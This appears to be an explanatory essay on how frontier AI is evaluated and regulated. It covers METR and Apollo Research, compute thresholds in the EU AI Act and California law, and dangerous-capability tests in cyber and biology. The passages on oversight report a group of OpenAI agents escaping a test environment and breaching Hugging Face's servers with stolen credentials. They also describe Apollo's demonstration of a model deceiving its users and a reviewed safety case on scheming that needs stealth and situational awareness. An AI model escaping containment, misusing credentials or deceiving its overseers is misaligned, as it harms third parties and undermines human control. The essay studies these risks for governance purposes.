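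Barnes wrote in 2024 that METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and that governments, companies or other outside groups could use the procedures it developed. METR was also open to doing third-party evaluations itself, depending partly on whether governments would require companies to give evaluators access.

A second organization, Apollo Research, opened in London on May 29, 2023, to detect deception, by which it meant models that appear aligned but are not (Apollo Research, 2023). An inability argument cannot cover this case, where a capable model behaves well for the testers. For the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived the people it was working for.

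Governments soon recruited from the same circle. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Christiano joined the American one, so he declined to be a board member or adviser of Barnes's organization, according to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British institute. That institute also hired Apollo to help build tests for deception, according to Apollo Research's (2024) review of its own first year.

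### Who pays the testers

METR is funded mainly by donations. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large grant, which came through a philanthropic program run by the conference organizer TED. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. It also receives money from the British institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free.

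Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR then accepted gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it no longer accepts any donation that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs.

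Apollo took a more commercial path. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 to start it (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), and after a year it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. Fundraising took up much of its leaders' time, and it lost some candidates to industry because it could not match the pay. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a product team to sell safety tools, starting with monitoring for AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). If AI developers buy these tools, Apollo will have more to lose from a harsh report than a charity would. It had described its policy on such conflicts two months earlier in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

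### What the testers get to see

Access has improved since GPT-4. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. Some tests are still hurried. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them.

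Both organizations now think it is a mistake to concentrate on testing finished models just before release. METR tried an alternative with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called periodically assessing a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release.

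An incident at OpenAI in July strengthened the case. A group of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research pointed out that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. Readers could therefore see where OpenAI had removed important material, but couldn't see the material itself.

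Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. Balesni had earlier helped launch Apollo and signed its founding post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023).

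Their accounts conflict with the company's. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on sensitive information, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

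Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But an evaluator inside a company depends on employees willing to explain what they know, and those employees may now be more careful, whatever the reason for the dismissals. In a joint letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups to place evaluators inside the company. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had signed them voluntarily. But he judged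 that they fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, its chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo's terms give OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

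## Choosing which models are covered: training-compute thresholds

METR and Apollo test the models that companies agree to show them. A law cannot leave that choice to the companies, so it has to define which models it covers. The packaging rule does this with a list of household substances, but a list of AI models would be out of date within months. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento instead used training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. This measure also applies to models nobody has built yet.

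### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over the whole training process. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

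A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

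For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would take 19,000 A100 chips ten weeks at full speed, which real training runs don't reach. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is almost exactly this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

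The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only that stage, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute and many companies may fine-tune the same model. But a recital of the EU's AI Act, which explains the law's intent, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The lawmakers' broader count has proved the better choice, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training.

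### What crossing a line does

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Does it cover the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on the AI Act | 10²³ | The model generally counts as general-purpose | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since rescinded) | 10²⁶ | The company had to report to the government | No |
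| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model" | No |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

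Crossing the compute threshold does not make a model illegal or require the provider to get a license to train or release it. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the argument too weak. If the argument succeeds, the provider is released from the extra duties but does not get a certificate of safety.

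None of these texts treats a model below the compute threshold as safe either. The Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk category regardless of its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The threshold in the American order only determined who had to report.

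A compute threshold supplies the scope, one of the five parts of a rule. A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations is covered by the law, but it has not passed or failed a safety test. The list of substances in the packaging rule works the same way, and a liquid missing from that list is not necessarily safe to drink. Lawmakers could set the threshold without the definition of safety that Russell found missing, and counting operations does not provide that definition.

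### Why compute

A provider should be able to tell early whether a rule applies to it. Recital 112 of the AI Act notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a report for the Commission also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that developers are usually sure of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. Nobody can test the model's capabilities at that point because it hasn't been trained yet.

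The count is also fairly easy to check. An inspector can calculate it from the model's parameters and training tokens, then again from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A large gap between the two results would suggest an error or a false report. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer did without seeing the model or its data. Erben and colleagues caution that the EU's legal authority to demand such information is unclear, and that no standard counting method covers all types of model.

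Outsiders without a company's records have a much harder time estimating training compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch AI therefore estimates the training compute of some models from their scores on public tests. For models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, which covers almost the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

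The main reason to use training compute is that it tends to rise with a model's ability. More compute lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and models with a lower loss tend to do better on other tasks. A more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is perfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk". But compute is hard to game, because using less of it with the same training method makes the model worse, whereas a developer could make a model score badly on a particular test while leaving it just as useful.

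Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶. A threshold that high leaves out most universities and small firms.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models for closer examination, and the results would determine which safeguards a developer needs. They argue that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying the authorities and running tests, while burdensome and lasting duties should depend on better evidence. Other laws already use such filters. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society, although reaching that number does not in itself make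 a platform harmful.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI developer. She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. She thought no one could have, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No model in use at the time reached the American threshold of 10²⁶, so it covered only hypothetical future models, even though models already in use had known faults. Some of those faults, such as leaking private data memorized in training, get worse as models grow, even when the models are far below either threshold.

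Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. These comparisons do less damage to the case for compute thresholds than they seem to, because they use parameter counts, while the laws set thresholds in operations. By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens takes the same amount. A small model can therefore outperform a larger one partly because its developer used the compute to train it on more text.

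That does not explain everything, since developers also learned to choose better data and train more efficiently. Heim and Koessler agreed that such progress weakens the link between compute and ability, but expected the change to be gradual. They also replied that Hooker had misdescribed what existing laws use thresholds for. Their position is more convincing here, because both the American order and the AI Act used the threshold mainly to decide who had to test and report. Hooker's objection is harder to answer for models that the threshold misses, since they get no extra examination unless a regulator notices them in some other way.

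### A fixed line in a moving field

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is far below California's threshold and just above Europe's. In the fourth year it will fall below Europe's too. The halving rate is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If the compute halves every eight months, the same ability will take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, less than half of Europe's threshold.

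Epoch AI's list of large models includes an example of this drift. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It thinks o4-mini, which OpenAI released two years later, probably took less than 10²⁵, yet o4-mini is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

Part of the reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the teacher is not being trained, so this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the regulator counts the synthetic data, as the EU recital suggests, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold.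 The teacher's own training might have taken many times more, and whether any of that counts toward the student's total depends on how training compute is defined.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when people run it. Developers have good commercial reasons to do all four, so these practices don't show that they are trying to escape the law, but the effect on the threshold is the same whatever the motive.

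Inference compute, which is spent when a model is used, is the hardest kind to bring under a training threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses about a thousand times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, though an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer made it, so the same model could be covered for one customer and exempt for another. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* found no compute-threshold regime that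 attaches a duty to inference.

Inference also makes a model's training compute harder to check. Erben and colleagues suggested that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported training compute. Epoch AI does not use its test-score method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their extra inference may change the relationship between training compute and scores.

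### More models above the line, and whether to move it

A growing number of models exceed the thresholds, even as useful abilities become available below them. Stanford HAI reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the compute for a typical leading training run rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about two years. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, with another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 25 identified models for which it had numerical estimates, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶, an estimate Epoch labels speculative) exceeded 10²⁶. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that at least 201 models met the lower European threshold of 10²³. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

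Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, while those who want to examine the most advanced models have to raise it as leading developers use more compute. Erben and colleagues chose the second purpose. They advised the Commission to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year, mainly because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number of models. If the forecast for 2028 is right, even a threshold of 10²⁶ will soon cover several times the 10 to 20 models they recommended.

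A threshold could also adjust automatically. Hooker proposed tying it to a percentile of the models released each year, and Erben and colleagues suggested one-tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, so the second rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and covered six of the 25 models with compute estimates. The 400-billion-parameter model would no longer have been covered. A moving threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it exempts older models when larger ones appear, even though the older models are no less dangerous than before.

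The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

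### Company size and measured ability

California combines compute with company size. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarizes as those with annual revenue over $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit, and a cleverer training method doesn't change it. It also shows whether a company can afford to comply. But it is an even less direct measure of danger than compute, because a startup with little revenue can train or modify a very capable model.

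An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also set a cost condition. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. A cost condition therefore raises the compute threshold automatically as computing power gets cheaper, even though the models just below the threshold become more capable.

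Laws also need a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines generally give such a company a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses about a hundredth of the original compute, so nearly everyone who fine-tunes the model stays below the threshold, including someone who trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

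Measured ability would be a better basis for scope than any of these. It is already the official criterion in the AI Act, where crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Hooker wanted an index that combines several measures of performance. But a regulator can apply such a criterion only after the developer has at least partly trained the model, and measuring ability takes far more work than calculating training compute, which requires multiplying three numbers. The developer also has a reason to want a low score. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would measure abilities only in models that have crossed a compute threshold.

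## Measuring dangerous capability and what a pass shows

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not what to look for in them. Developers and government institutes mostly test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would enable serious harm, such as exploiting unknown software flaws or guiding a beginner through making a virus. A model passes if it fails the test's tasks. Its developer can then make the inability argument, on which Barnes built her plan, that the model is safe in this respect because it cannot do the harmful thing.

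*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It defines inability strictly, as a claim that holds even if the model has no safeguards. A developer can also argue from *control*, where safeguards stop the model from doing harm, or from *trustworthiness*, where the model could do harm but consistently behaves well. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it.

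The argument is simple because it doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave. A model that can't break into a hospital's network may still try whenever someone asks it to. A pass therefore shows only that the model lacks the capability, and it isn't evidence of safe behavior or of what a stronger version would do. A model that completes the tasks isn't necessarily dangerous in use, but its developer needs a different argument that it is safe.

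### From a feared harm to a pass mark

Testers start with a threat model, which names an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one example from a template by Goemans and colleagues, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers cannot try every attack, so the template focuses on the easiest ones, assuming that a model that is no help with those won't be much help with harder ones. This works for familiar kinds of attack, but nobody can list the new kinds that AI might make possible, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those.

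A threat model can also be wrong about what an attack requires. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both. Lacking either one would rule out such harm if the harm really requires both.

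*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a six-person outside team, disputed that premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set a financial threshold of $1 billion. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls short of that threshold.

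Next, testers pick tasks to stand in for the real harm. In security these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. For an inability argument, the tasks should be easier than causing the real harm, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one too. But models become able to do easy tasks early, and the developer can then no longer use the argument, even if the model is still far from capable of the real attack.

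The next step is elicitation, which the packaging testers did in a simple form when they showed children how the package opens. AI testers decide which tools the model gets, how much text it may write, how many attempts it has and whether to train it further for the task. They should also switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Someone else may later add whatever the testers leave out. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether its safety case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it.

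Testers then need a human baseline, because a score means little without a comparison. If the worry is that AI will help beginners, testers should compare beginners who have AI with beginners who have only the internet. If testers overestimate how well people do without AI, they will underestimate how much AI adds.

The threshold, or pass mark, in the template is that the model must not enable the non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Two honest testers could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". Goemans and colleagues also put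 their threshold in words, because they thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one and that a number would suggest more rigor than the method has. Aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold depends on failure rates that engineers can measure, and nothing comparable exists for a model's misuse.

The last choice is a safety margin, the distance between the result that triggers action and the level that would be dangerous. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level. If the margin is too narrow, a model can reach that level before the next test.

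### What fifty failures show

Suppose testers run a model 50 times on a hacking task and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 10 percent, such a streak would be very unlikely (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If the rate were 1 percent, it would be quite ordinary (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which the streak would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

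The testers can then say with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 6 percent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit when every run fails. After 12 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent. After 300 it could be 1 percent, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1 percent.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so a success rate of 5.8 percent is less reassuring than it would be for a defender who faces one attempt. At that rate, 12 independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success, and 50 have a 95 percent chance.

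The calculation also assumes that the 50 runs resemble later use, and better elicitation can break that assumption. Suppose the model fails because the program running it cuts off long outputs from its tools. It will fail whether it is run 50 times or 5,000, and the calculated upper limit on its success rate will shrink toward zero as the runs increase. If someone outside the team then fixes the program, the model might succeed four times in ten. The arithmetic was correct, but it described the model together with one team's software, and the attempts all failed for the same reason. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but only a different or more determined team of testers can reduce the uncertainty about elicitation.

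### Zero Energy

A success is more informative, because a model that has done something can do it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on the hardest so far.

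Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Most earlier exercises of this kind contained a weakness for the solver to find, but Zero Energy's designers planted none. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers.

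OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in these conditions above 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

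The conditions matter a good deal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from the institute's technical report:

- The testers had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
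- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent updates.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike those of most organizations.

Disabling the safeguards was right for this test because an inability argument has to hold without them. The task was easier than a real attack on a similar company because there were no defenders and the setup contained a mistake, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the models would succeed against an alert security team. But they refute the claim that these models cannot compromise a hardened network without human help. A developer who wanted to keep an inability argument would have to limit it to actively defended networks and would need evidence for that narrower claim.

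AISI said the models might also do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If the testers had stopped every run at 70 million tokens, they would have recorded about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes as failures.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by a security company, suggests how easily shorter tests can mislead. In Irregular's short simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94 percent success and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. On the longer Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. Part of the reason may be that a long attack has many steps, so a small gain on short tasks can become a very large one on long tasks. For illustration, an attack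 of 50 steps, each with a 94 percent chance of success and no retries, would succeed less than 5 percent of the time, though real models can retry a failed step.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model then solved a hardened network in every run it completed for the British institute. The two organizations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and the setup mistake helped the model. But a regulator with only Irregular's report could reasonably have accepted an inability argument, and the institute's results seriously weaken that argument.

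### Biology's zone of ambiguity

For biological weapons, the evidence is much less clear. In a February post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to do well on most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the scores didn't make a strong case that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

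When models scored below biologists on quick written tests, companies could use those scores to help rule out danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the wet-lab trial's organizers. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test items are no longer informative about new models, though a group of harder ones still is. Models' recent gains were concentrated in hard items that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

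Anthropic didn't name the trial it supported, but the description fits one run by the research group Active Site, with funding from an AI industry body that includes Anthropic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organizers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory methods. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

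Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Too few people completed the tasks to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first success rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

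The trial was too small because its organizers had overestimated the beginners. They assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They later calculated that, at the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters were also wrong, predicting that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

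There were some signs of a benefit. Hong and colleagues found that 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and that the AI group did so about six days earlier. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

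AI helped beginners much more when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their overall accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The table compares some of that study's results with those of the laboratory trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
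| Questions on human pathogens (average score) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments (average score) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Growing cells in the lab (share who succeeded) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core lab tasks (share who succeeded) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from doing and watching, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

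Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and chats. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces, which they could do on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces and only 12 succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), though some of the others might have failed even with the right pieces and method. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a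 larger effect.

How a regulator should read the trial depends on whether the authority has to show that AI helps beginners make viruses or the developer has to show that it doesn't help much, because the trial showed neither. If developers had to show that AI at most doubles the success rate, for example, these models would fail, because the data don't rule out a larger increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a follow-up survey in which forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold increase, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These were guesses, but a regulator will need some such estimate to choose a threshold.

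### A claim with an expiry date

Such tests can prove that a capability exists but never that it is absent, as the 50 failures show. Critics often object to the tests on this ground, but the same objection would rule out most engineering, because no test proves that a bridge will never fall. Engineers leave a margin and inspect the bridge again later. A developer can similarly make a more limited claim, that the model is below the dangerous level by some margin and will probably remain so until a given date.

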